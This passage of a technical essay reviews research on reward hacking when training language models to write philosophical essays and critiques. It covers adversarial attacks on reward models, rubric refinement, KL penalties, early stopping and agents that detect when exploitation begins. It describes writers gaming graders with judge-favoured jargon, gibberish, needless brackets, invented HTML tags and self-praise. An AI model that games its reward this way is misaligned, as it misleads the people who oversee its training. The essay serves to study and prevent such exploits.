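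*HARVE* (2026) patches the reward model's parameters without any training. Many reward models represent a text as a list of numbers and compute its score as a weighted sum of them. The method uses a few pairs of good and exploitative answers to estimate which directions in this representation correspond to exploits, then removes those directions from the weights. According to the paper, this made eight reward models more robust than fine-tuning did on a benchmark of 1,203 such pairs. The benchmark consists of known exploits, so success on it is weaker evidence about exploits a writer has yet to discover. For the method to work in philosophy, exploits would also have to differ from good arguments in a consistent way.

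When a language model grades with a rubric, the simplest fix is to edit the rubric, but this may have little effect. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, tried to improve a judge that scored the quality of code in 54 directories. The original judge matched the reference score exactly for 25 of them. Four rounds of edits, including stricter definitions and limits on the score for known defects, left the number between 23 and 25, although two of the rounds targeted specific faults Wahi had found in the judge's scoring. The number rose to 28 when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after it, but a gain of three directories in a single run is weak evidence that the order matters this much.

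Wahi also found that a model can exploit a judge's vocabulary. The model rewrote a contract-checking system's instructions so that the system filled its explanations with terms the judge favoured. The system's pass rate for reasoning rose from 23% to 80%, but it became no better at finding defects. An essay rubric that calls for "equivocation" or "question-begging" by name could encourage a writer to use those words whether or not they apply.

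### Refining a rubric on strong answers

Rubric edits may be more useful if they concentrate on the answers that influence training most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that these are the answers near the top of the grader's ranking. In their model of training, the writer ends up producing each answer with a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(grader's score ÷ β)

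A smaller β means stronger training. If the starting writer's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, then after training, answers originally in the top tenth make up 63% of the output and those from the bottom half make up less than 1%. Ranking the weak answers in the wrong order therefore does little harm, but mistakes in ranking the top answers can ruin the result.

Zhang and colleagues use this result to decide how to improve a rubric before training. GPT-4.1 first writes criteria for a prompt. The researchers collect answers from stronger models, score them with these criteria, and take the two best. GPT-4.1 then identifies differences between the two answers and turns them into new or more precise criteria. Repeating the process refines the rubric to capture ever finer distinctions between good answers. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion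 that the answer must call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the different rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. They also measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two strong answers was better, counting ties as errors.

| How GPT-4.1 wrote the rubric | Health: comparisons won | Finance: comparisons won | Agreement on strong answers |
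|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| Refined with one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Refined with four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the criteria and to choose the winners, so that they could test the rubric without any difference in preferences between its author and the judge. The win rates therefore don't show whether GPT-4.1's judgments were right. Scores on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, rose from 0.300 to 0.351, which gives some independent support.

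Refinement mainly delayed overfitting. In longer runs, the writers trained with the original rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly. Those trained with the most refined rubrics kept their gains much longer but eventually declined too. The refined rubrics still disagreed with GPT-4.1, or produced a tie, on about half of the strong pairs.

For philosophical arguments, the procedure depends on whether the model that writes the criteria can tell which of two good-looking answers is better. Given two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument that reject different premises, a model that made Opus 4's mistake would add a criterion rewarding the wrong critique. The pool consisted of other models' answers, so it wouldn't include exploits that the writer develops later. A developer could add the writer's newest high-scoring essays to the pool and refine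 the rubric again, but someone would still have to recognise which are bad.

### Searching for a reward model's weaknesses

A developer can also look for exploits before the writer finds them, by training a second model to attack the grader. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) did this with two reward models, a target and a comparison model. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to write answers that the target scored above the starting model's average but the comparison model scored very low. They kept the answers on which the two reward models disagreed unusually strongly, and paired each with a better-than-average answer from the starting model. They added about 1,000 of these pairs, with the attacker's answer marked as worse, to the training data for a new version of the target. Then they attacked the new version and repeated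 the process.

The attacks revealed weaknesses in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the attacker's answer was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively.

Training the reward model on these examples let the writer improve for two to three times as many steps as it did with an ordinary reward model. The best quality its writing reached rose only slightly, so the result is stronger evidence that adversarial training delays overfitting than that it greatly improves the writing. Using more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, probably because the attacks were too similar to one another. After two rounds, further training brought almost no gain and the attacker could no longer find weaknesses,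 though a different attacker might have. The procedure took about three times as much computing time as ordinary training.

The new examples were labelled "worse" because the comparison model gave them low scores, so the new information came from that model and not from people. If both reward models overrate the same bad answer, the method doesn't find it, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. In philosophy, the opposite mistake is also likely. If the target rightly gave an original argument a high score but the comparison model wrongly gave it a low one, the argument would enter the training data as an example of bad work.

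Disagreement was a useful sign of low quality only in extreme cases. Its correlation with quality, as measured by a larger reward model, was −0.05 among the starting model's ordinary answers and −0.70 among the attacker's answers. However, the attacker's answers were grossly defective, and a fluent essay with one bad inference may be more like the ordinary answers.

Later studies support the general approach. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that a language-model judge preferred writers trained with adversarially trained reward models to those trained with the original reward model. Increasing the adversarial training from medium to high strength made no significant difference. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), one model searches for exploits while another learns to detect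 them from the reward model's internal representations. The paper reports that a detector trained in one domain also helped in others. Even so, a detector trained on padded or flattering answers might not recognise a subtle error in an argument.

### What fresh labels add

Retraining the grader on the writer's own essays has an advantage over retraining it on artificial attacks, because it targets errors that affect training. But the labeler must not make the same mistakes as the grader. Suppose a developer takes the 100 essays that the grader scored highest, and 40 of them rest on a bad inference. An expert who finds 36 of these provides 36 corrections. A model that makes most of the grader's mistakes might find only 8, and the other 32 would enter the training data labeled as good.

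Baldo and colleagues tested retraining without fresh human labels. They built about 15,000 new pairs from their counselling writer's answers. In each pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, while the rejected answer triggered at least one penalty. They trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so. Its accuracy on test data was almost the same as before (78.6% against 78.5%). A writer trained with the new model again improved at first and then declined while its reward kept rising, though most of the exploits were different from the earlier ones.

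This result shows that correcting thousands of examples of known exploits may leave many unknown ones. It doesn't show that retraining is useless. The old reward model had helped to choose the preferred answers, so its other mistakes could pass into the new data. The labels also covered only the patterns that GLM 5.2 had already found, and psychologists reading the same answers might have noticed other faults.

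The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that graders that change along with the writer still need human preference data from outside the system, because otherwise the writer and the grader may settle on a better-disguised form of exploitation.

If every rejected essay in the training data comes from the newest writer model and every preferred one from older models, the grader may learn to mark down the newest model's style. To avoid this, the developer should have experts label both good and bad essays by the same model, without showing them the grader's scores. The developer should also keep some older essays in the training data so that the grader doesn't lose what it learned from them.

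### A judge trained on expert ratings of critiques

The 2026 post *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, to predict the expert ratings in Cooper and colleagues' dataset. It is the closest test of what expert labels can add in philosophy.

The judge reads the argument and the critique, assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9, and gives the weighted average as its rating. If it gives 8 and 9 a probability of 0.5 each, the rating is 8.5. The same argument and critique get the same rating every time. The judge doesn't write out any reasoning, so it takes little compute to run, and the experts have to supply only ratings, which are much easier to produce than examples of good reasoning.

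The researchers changed only a small set of added parameters, training the model towards a bell-shaped distribution centred on the expert's rating. This penalises a near miss much less than a large error. Training only on the average would have allowed strange solutions, such as equal probabilities for 3 and 9, which average to 6 but express extreme uncertainty rather than a judgement that the critique is worth a 6.

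The untrained Qwen model ranked critiques almost as accurately without reasoning as with it. Its ranking error, a weighted measure of how often a judge orders two critiques differently from the experts, was 0.108 without reasoning and 0.100 with it. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, had an error of 0.065 without reasoning and 0.050 with it.

The researchers divided the data into training and test critiques in five different ways. After three epochs, or passes through the training data, the judge ranked the test critiques better than the untrained model in all five splits. It closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one split, the researchers continued for twelve epochs and found a much larger gain:

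| Ranking error on the test critiques of one split | Before training | After 3 epochs | After 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English originals | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translations | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The longer run used 262 training critiques, compared with 343 in the shorter one, because the researchers set some aside for validation. A few hundred expert ratings were therefore enough to halve the error, though only one split supports this larger reduction.

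Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques, especially those written by models. One test split contained 58 model-written critiques that the experts had rated at 0.1 or lower. The untrained judge scored 29% of these at 0.9 or higher, and the trained judge scored none that high. For 42 human-written critiques that the experts rated equally low, the share fell from 10% to zero. The difference between 29% and 10% may partly arise because judge models had filtered the model-written critiques before the experts saw them, which favoured critiques that such models overrate. Training a writer against a grader also favours critiques that the grader overrates, but much more strongly.

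A result of zero out of 58 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and training could make any remaining cases more common. Milder overrating also matters, because if the trained judge gives a worthless critique 0.7 and the others in its group 0.6, GRPO will reinforce the worthless one. Once a writer stops producing obviously bad critiques, its training will depend on how well the judge distinguishes good critiques from excellent ones. The judge improved less at this, and according to Zhang and colleagues' analysis, errors at this end of the scale do the most damage.

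Another test was whether the judge had merely learned to dislike a certain style. When the critiques were reworded, the trained judge kept its lead over the untrained one, and its ratings stayed very close to those it gave the originals. Results on the Mandarin translations were less consistent. After three epochs, the trained judge did worse on them than the untrained one in two of the five splits, but the twelve-epoch run suggests that this was partly because training had stopped too early.

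These tests make it unlikely that the gains come only from memorised wording, but the researchers point out that they can't exclude cues that survive rewriting. For example, a critique that correctly describes an argument as valid but identifies the wrong premise as containing the conclusion would have the same structure in Mandarin. A better test would keep the style and change the substance, for example by changing which premise the critique identifies, and check whether the rating changes as it should.

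The researchers had not yet trained a writer against this judge, and they expect reward hacking to be a major challenge when someone does. They showed that expert ratings can improve a grader of philosophical critiques, but not how long the improvement would last in training. To find out, a developer could train a writer against the judge, have experts rate the critiques the judge scores highest, and retrain the judge on those ratings. Repeating this several times would show whether each new judge delays exploitation by about the same amount, or whether exploits eventually become rarer.

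### Graders that overfit their calibration set

A retrained grader can overfit to the labels used to improve it. Wahi tuned the instructions of the code-quality judge on 15 directories until its scores exactly matched the human scores on 80% of them. With the same instructions, the judge matched the human scores on 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set included the 15 directories and the judge still matched on 12 of them, it matched on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

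Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. With 15 directories, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points even without any tuning. People had also scored only those 15. The scores for the other 39 came from a model that Wahi's team had adjusted to match the human scores, and the judge may have agreed less with that model than it would have with people. Still, a developer who had seen only the 80% figure would have been much too confident in the judge.

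If the developer keeps the best-scoring of several grader versions in each round of retraining, that version's score tends to overstate its accuracy (the winner's curse). Each round therefore needs some newly labelled essays used only to test the chosen version. These essays should answer different prompts from those in the training data. If experts have rated five critiques of the same argument, a grader can learn from four of them which premise is wrong, then do well on the fifth without getting better at judging arguments.

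The test set also has to be large enough. If a grader agrees with the experts on 80% of 20 essays, the margin of error is about 18 points, and with 100 essays it is still about 8. A developer who retrains the grader five times and tests each version on 100 new essays would need 500 expert-labelled essays for testing alone.

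## KL penalties and early stopping

Expert labels are expensive, so developers also use a cheaper method and limit how far the writer can move from its starting model. They can subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the two models, or end training early. In both cases, they assume that a grader makes fewer mistakes on the kinds of essay the starting model already writes than on unfamiliar ones.

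### The penalised objective

With a KL penalty, training maximises

average score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The coefficient β is the penalty per nat of KL divergence from the reference model. If β is 0.1, a change that moves the writer one nat further from that model must raise the average score by more than 0.1 to improve the penalized objective.

As in Zhang and colleagues' model of training, the best possible writer under this objective produces each essay with probability

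starting probability × exp(score ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the scores as the evidence.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a recent version. If π* stands for the probabilities in the formula, then score = β × ln(π* × Z ÷ starting probability). Substituting this into the objective cancels the starting probabilities and leaves

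β × ln Z − β × KL divergence of the writer from π*

The first term doesn't depend on the writer, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the writer matches π* exactly.

For a worked case, suppose that 10% of the starting model's essays are persuasive but unsound. The grader gives these 0.9 and all the others 0.6, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the odds of an unsound essay by exp(0.3 ÷ 0.1), which is about 20. The odds rise from 1 to 9 against to about 2.2 to 1 in favour, so unsound essays make up 69% of the output. If *p* is the starting share and *q* the final one, this costs

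KL = q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)) = 0.69 × ln(6.9) + 0.31 × ln(0.34) ≈ 1 nat

The writer pays a penalty of 0.1 and gains 0.18 in average score. Other values of β give these results:

| β | Unsound essays | KL divergence (nats) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.005 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2.2 | 0.89 |

β controls how closely the writer follows the grader, including where the grader is wrong. A large β therefore holds back unsound essays, but it holds back good essays with the same score just as much. Suppose another 10% of the starting essays are excellent and sound, and also score 0.9. The excellent and the unsound essays each grow to 42% of the output with β at 0.1, but only to 13% with β at 1. No value of β changes the ratio between them, because they have the same starting probability and the same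 score.

In GRPO, the penalty can also be weaker than β suggests. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is about 0.09 at the start of the worked case. If the developer applies the penalty after this division, a β of 0.1 acts like 0.009 on the original reward scale, and the model ends up writing almost only unsound essays.

### Why fluent sophistry is cheap

Suppose the writer adopts a habit in all its essays, and the starting model showed that habit in a share *p* of them. If the relative probabilities of the essays with the habit stay the same, each becomes 1/*p* times as probable as before, so the KL divergence is ln(1/*p*). This is the smallest divergence at which the writer can show the habit in every essay. It is 2.3 nats for a habit found in 10% of the starting model's essays, 4.6 nats for 1%, and 13.8 nats for one in a million. This minimum depends only on how common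 the habit was, not on how much harm it does.

A KL penalty also discourages gibberish, because gibberish is very improbable under the starting model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for strings that a reward model would overrate. The highest-scoring string they found had a log probability of about −1,340 under the starting model, a version of Llama. A writer that used this string in only 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the starting model and gain about 0.026 in average reward. With the same divergence, it could instead adopt in every answer a habit that Llama shows in about one answer in 630,000.

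Language models learn from text in which unsound arguments are much more common than gibberish, and often well written. Critiques that wrongly allege circularity, for example, look much like those that rightly do. A KL penalty therefore protects well against gibberish but poorly against persuasive but unsound arguments.

Changing the starting model could make the penalty more useful. If only 0.1% of the starting model's essays were persuasive but unsound, then with the scores and β from the worked case, such essays would make up 2% of the trained model's output instead of 69%. A developer might achieve this by fine-tuning the starting model on essays vetted by philosophers, but this again takes expert time.

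### Curves of real quality against KL

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how real quality changes as a writer moves away from its starting model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold standard. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and then optimised answers against the small models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence is

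KL = ln(n) − (n − 1) ÷ n

so choosing from 1,000 answers costs 5.9 nats and choosing from 60,000 costs 10.

If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold-standard scores, measured from the starting model's average:

best-of-*n*: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

In both formulas, *a* describes the early gains and *b* describes how quickly further optimisation undoes them, but their values differ between the two methods. The gold score rises until d reaches a ÷ (2b) for best-of-*n*, or exp(a ÷ b − 1) for reinforcement learning, and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats.

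Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so quality peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. Larger writers started with better quality but peaked at almost the same KL divergence as smaller ones. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling to produce the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

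Random error in the scores can't explain the decline by itself. If the errors were normally distributed, independent of quality and as variable as quality, half of any rise in score would be a real improvement in quality, so quality would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues think the decline occurred mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike those the reward models were trained on.

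Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their runs. When they added penalties of different sizes, the gold score still depended only on how far the writer had moved from the starting model. A heavier penalty made the writer settle closer to that model, much as earlier stopping would have. At any given distance, the penalty raised the small reward model's score without measurably raising the gold score, which widened the gap between them. This suggests that a penalty can lower the level at which exploitation settles, but gives up as much real improvement as early stopping does. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend heavily on the training settings.

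The formula for reinforcement learning also suggests what a developer could gain by retraining the reward model. If training covers the same total distance in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score becomes

d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

Each additional stage adds less to the gain, *b* × *d* × ln *k*. The calculation assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for every reward model and that the distances are additive. Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

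### What later studies found

Direct alignment methods, which train the writer on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, show the same curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted their results, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

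*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of training data to the analysis. It proposes that performance grows roughly with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, whichever is smaller. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold-standard model fitted this relationship closely. Once data is the limit, each extra nat of useful KL budget requires multiplying the number of comparisons by a constant factor. This is discouraging for philosophy, where even a few hundred expert ratings are hard to collect.

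Studies that used language models as graders disagree about whether a KL penalty helps. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a non-reasoning grader, with KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and with no penalty. According to their gold-standard judge, the Llama model exploited the grader to a similar extent in every run. Mahmoud and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01 in all their main runs, and exploitation of the weaker grader still increased. They did not compare these with runs without a penalty, so the penalty may have prevented worse exploitation.

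*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a better result for a KL penalty on school mathematics. A small Qwen model, given the correct answer, graded each solution from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the model being trained soon learned to raise its scores with unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags, and its accuracy peaked early. A KL penalty prevented excessive exploitation of the grader.

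Differences in the kind of exploit may explain part of this disagreement. Solutions full of brackets and invented tags are improbable under the starting model, so a KL penalty penalizes them much more heavily than exploits that look like ordinary prose. This explanation is consistent with the ln(1/*p*) calculation, but it is only a guess because the experiments also differed in their tasks, graders and training settings. If it is right, results on essays will probably be closer to those of Liu and colleagues.

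### Rare essays with enormous errors

Kwa and colleagues find that a KL penalty can fail completely, even if the writer hardly changes, when the grader's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential function as the error gets larger.

Suppose that, for any large *t*, the starting model has probability 1/*t*³ of producing an essay that the grader overrates by *t* points. A writer trained to produce such essays with probability 10/*t* gains about 10 points on average. Raising the probability of a rare kind of essay from *p* to a small share α adds a KL divergence of about α × ln(α ÷ *p*). If *t* is 1,000, the writer produces the overrated essays 1% of the time, and the divergence is 0.16 nats. If *t* is a million, it produces them once in 100,000 essays, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. As *t* grows, the divergence shrinks towards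 zero while the average gain stays at about 10 points, even though the essays are on average no better than before.

This doesn't work if the errors are light-tailed. With a starting probability of exp(−*t*), the same gain of 10 points requires about 10 nats of KL divergence, however large *t* is.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two reward models, though the results for one were ambiguous on random text. A grader that marks essays from 0 to 10 can't have heavy-tailed errors, because its scale limits how large an error can be. GRPO adds another limit, since no essay in a group of four can have an advantage above +1.73. Heavy-tailed errors are therefore a concern mainly for reward models with unlimited scores.

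But a fixed scale isn't enough to make a KL penalty safe, because the worked case needed only scores of 0.6 and 0.9. Kwa and colleagues also prove that quality can rise without limit as the penalty weakens if the errors are light-tailed. The proof requires the error to be independent of quality and quality to have no upper limit, and they acknowledge that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice. Independence fails if a grader mainly overrates bad arguments that sound convincing.

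### Alternatives to KL

One alternative is to measure the distance from the starting model differently. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) argues that KL is too weak to prevent overfitting and adds the *chi-squared divergence*. This is the average ratio of new to starting probabilities, minus 1, while KL is the average logarithm of that ratio. If a habit starts in a fraction *p* of essays and the model comes to use it in all of them, the chi-squared penalty is 1/*p* − 1, which is 9 for a habit that starts in 10% of essays and 999 for one that starts in 0.1%. The KL penalties are 2.3 and 6.9 nats, so chi-squared penalizes rare habits more heavily relative to common ones. The paper proves that its method limits overfitting when a model learns from a fixed set of comparisons. The method offers little protection against a bad habit that is already common,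 and it still penalizes a sound and an unsound essay equally if they have the same starting probability.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes changing the reference model in the KL penalty. A model trained to imitate a trusted person learns that person's behavior only approximately, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. The paper replaces this model with a pessimistic imitator, which assigns low probability to anything the person might never do. Staying close to the pessimistic imitator guarantees staying at least as close to the person. However, the imitator may be so cautious that no useful writing model is close to it, and people may have to keep intervening. For essays, the trusted person would have to be a careful philosopher, and the method would inherit that philosopher's mistakes.

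Gradient regularisation, the method named in the title of the 2026 mathematics study, penalises large training gradients rather than distance from the starting model. It therefore favours writers whose reward would barely change if their parameters changed slightly. In the experiment with the small Qwen grader, it prevented excessive exploitation, as the KL penalty did, and the final writer was more accurate. The gradient also grew when exploitation began in the unregularised run, which might serve as a warning. According to the paper, however, the method could itself cause exploitation with some reward functions, and the size of the gradient would then be misleading.

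### Stopping at a KL budget

The simplest stopping rule is to end training when the writer's KL divergence from its starting model reaches a set limit. Choosing that limit takes expert judgement, even though measuring the divergence does not. Exploitation began at about 5 to 7 nats in one of Haosen Wang's pairings of writer and grader, and at 14 to 16 in another with a stronger grader. A limit of 10 nats would have stopped training too late in the first pairing and needlessly early in the second.

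A developer therefore needs a gold standard to set the limit, and must set it again after changing the grader, the writer or the training method. For essays, this means a trial run in which experts read samples from several checkpoints. Even then, a persuasive habit found in 10% of essays can spread to all of them with a KL divergence of as little as 2.3 nats. If useful learning requires more than that, any KL limit that allows the learning also leaves room for the habit.

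### Stopping when a held-out score falls

A developer can instead stop training when a held-out judge's score starts to fall, and return to the checkpoint where it was highest. This doesn't require a KL limit, but it uses the judge as a substitute for the gold standard. If the text that fools the grader also fools the judge, as happened with the gold-standard judge of Liu and colleagues, the judge's score won't fall.

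A small fall in the average score between two checkpoints may be due to chance. If the changes in individual prompts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average change over 200 prompts has a standard error of about 1.1 points. A developer could wait to stop training until several checkpoints in a row score below the best one, though this requires some extra training.

Early stopping saves more computing time when evaluations are frequent. *EvalStop* (2026), a system for deciding when to end training jobs on shared hardware, saved 24% of the planned time when it evaluated the models after every 5% of training, but less than 1% when it did so after every 30%. These figures don't measure the quality of the resulting models. According to the paper, the training loss can't replace evaluations because it falls or stays flat whether or not the model is exploiting its reward.

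Exploitation can also spread quickly once it starts. Wang and colleagues' writers exploited a planted bias in six runs. In five of these, the behaviour became at least 40% more frequent within 100 steps of onset, so a developer who evaluates every 200 steps could miss the whole rise.

*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before training begins, when reward exploitation will take hold. In its dataset of 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems, the onset depended on the training settings and chance as well as on how often the starting model exploited the reward. Its simulator predicted onset times better than five real training runs with the same settings did. The paper reports that using the simulator to order the prompts and identify risky ones delayed onset by 96.6% and improved performance on the task. Putting easy prompts before hard ones made exploitation worse, and sampling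 more answers per prompt made it start sooner. A developer could use such forecasts to decide when to begin frequent checks. But the forecasts depend on past runs in which someone could identify exploitation reliably, which is much harder with essays than with programs.

Early stopping can work better than a KL penalty if the signal to stop is good. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training when a detector indicated reward hacking, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one trained with a KL penalty. The paper attributes this to the penalty restricting the writer throughout training, even while the writer is still improving.

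A training method can appear to reduce exploitation only because the writer learns more slowly under it. To check for this, Yang and colleagues also tracked the grader's full-rubric score on the training domain. If a new method lowers exploitation at step 600 but the writer has also learned less by then, stopping the ordinary run earlier might have done just as well.

### The self-internalization gap

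Mahmoud and colleagues' method for choosing a stopping point uses no judge, only the writer's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, the writer answers 300 prompts ten times each with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable each answer is for the same writer with and without the rubric:

self-internalization gap = average of (log probability per token without the rubric − log probability per token with the rubric)

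If an answer's average log probability per token (a word or part of a word) is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, its gap is −0.3. The average gap is normally negative because the writer produced the answers with the rubric in view. It approaches zero as the writer learns to write the same way without the rubric as with it. With its sign reversed, the average gap estimates a KL divergence per token between the current writer with the rubric and the same writer without it, rather than between the current writer and the starting model.

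The developer stops at the checkpoint where the gap is closest to zero. In all four main runs, this was within 100 steps of the checkpoint that the panel of three judges scored highest. With the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped closing partway through training, while the grader's own score was highest at or near the end. The correlation between the gap and the panel's score ranged from 0.91 to 0.97, but any two measures that rise for most of a run will be strongly correlated.

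In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the test with larger writers. Selecting by the gap and selecting by the panel gave the same checkpoint for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter writers, and checkpoints 75 steps apart for the 32-billion-parameter writer. Compared with selecting by the panel, selecting by the gap lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13%, while selecting by the training grader lowered it by between 0.45% and 1.81%. The training grader's losses are small too, so these runs don't show how well the gap would work if quality collapsed.

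The gap could also close because the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in both runs with the weaker grader. The panel's average score for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, well above the writer's scores without the rubric. Increased length can't explain the result either, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

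The method probably works because the writer understands the rubric better than the weak grader applies it. As the writer learns tricks that this grader rewards, it becomes less likely to give the answers it would give after reading the rubric. This would also explain the method's main weakness, which is that the gap can't be used to detect something the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the gap kept closing until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model's answers.

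A developer can choose a checkpoint by this method without a gold standard, by picking the one with the highest value. But the developer needs a gold standard to check that this checkpoint is really the best, at least when the method is new to a field. In philosophy, the writer may misunderstand the argument even when it can see the rubric. If the writer must identify which premise of the Aunt Dahlia argument fails, and it would choose the wrong one even with the rubric, then learning to make the same mistake without the rubric moves the gap closer to zero.

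### Finding the onset in training logs

A developer can also have a model search the training logs for signs of exploitation. Such a detector is normally hard to test because nobody knows exactly when exploitation began. Partly to solve this problem, Wang and colleagues planted their biases in a test environment called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL).

They define the onset as the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the rewarded feature both pass set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step. For one bias towards certain words, all 12 onset steps were between 91 and 95. For a bias towards a three-part format, they ranged from 301 to 443 because the format spread gradually. A single onset step can therefore suggest more precision than the data supports.

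The researchers then gave a detection agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from six runs, but not the planted bonus. The agent could read answers from any step, run calculations and record hypotheses. They compared this agent with Claude Code, a general programming agent, and with a simpler monitor that examined three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Detector | Runs in which it found exploitation | Total error in those runs (steps) |
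|---|---|---|
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 198 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 274 |
| Simple monitor, without scores | 3 of 6 | 217 |
| Simple monitor, with scores | 3 of 6 | 300 |

The gradual format run accounted for 82 of the detection agent's 120 steps of error, though the agent's estimate for that run was still within the range of plausible onsets. A search cost about five cents. The agent succeeded by comparing early, middle and late answers, choosing a suspicious feature, measuring how often it appeared, and narrowing down the steps where it became common. In a trial with another model, the agent mainly compared the first and last checkpoints and put the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

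An agent can estimate the onset accurately and still misdiagnose the cause. In the medical run with a bonus for self-praise, a version of the agent with a different Qwen model was only one step off on the onset but wrongly blamed a formatting template. A developer who changed the rubric based on that diagnosis would have left the real fault in place.

All six runs contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also had the complete logs, including the late steps where the exploit was obvious. During training, it would have to recognise the exploit from its first appearances, so this evidence better supports using the agent after training, to choose an earlier checkpoint.

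The agent can report that a pattern has become common among high-scoring answers without a gold standard, but someone still has to decide whether the pattern is a fault. Wang and colleagues knew it was a fault because they had planted the bonus, and the features left obvious traces in the text. They acknowledge that subtler exploits may require human readers or stronger evaluation. For example, if the share of a writer's critiques that allege circularity rose from 10% to 60%, an agent could find the training step where the rise began by counting them, but someone would have to check the critiques against the arguments to tell whether the writer was exploiting the grader.

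## Critic models that search for flaws

A critic, a model that searches a text for flaws, could do some of this checking. A grader's score of 6 is hard to verify, but a critic's output is a specific claim, such as "the first paragraph uses 'free' to mean uncoerced, and the fourth uses it to mean uncaused", which a reader can check by comparing the two paragraphs.

Finding one flaw may be easier than scoring a whole essay, because a single bad inference can justify a low mark, while a grader that gives full marks has to be right about every step of the argument. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model may notice flaws in answers it wrote itself, because recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, just as checking the solution to a puzzle is usually easier than finding one.

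The advantage disappears if the criticism is as hard to assess as the original text. Saunders and colleagues give the example of an answer about climate change, where a criticism may raise economic questions that depend on climate predictions. Even short philosophical criticisms can be hard to assess. For example, Claude Opus 4 overrated a brief critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument.

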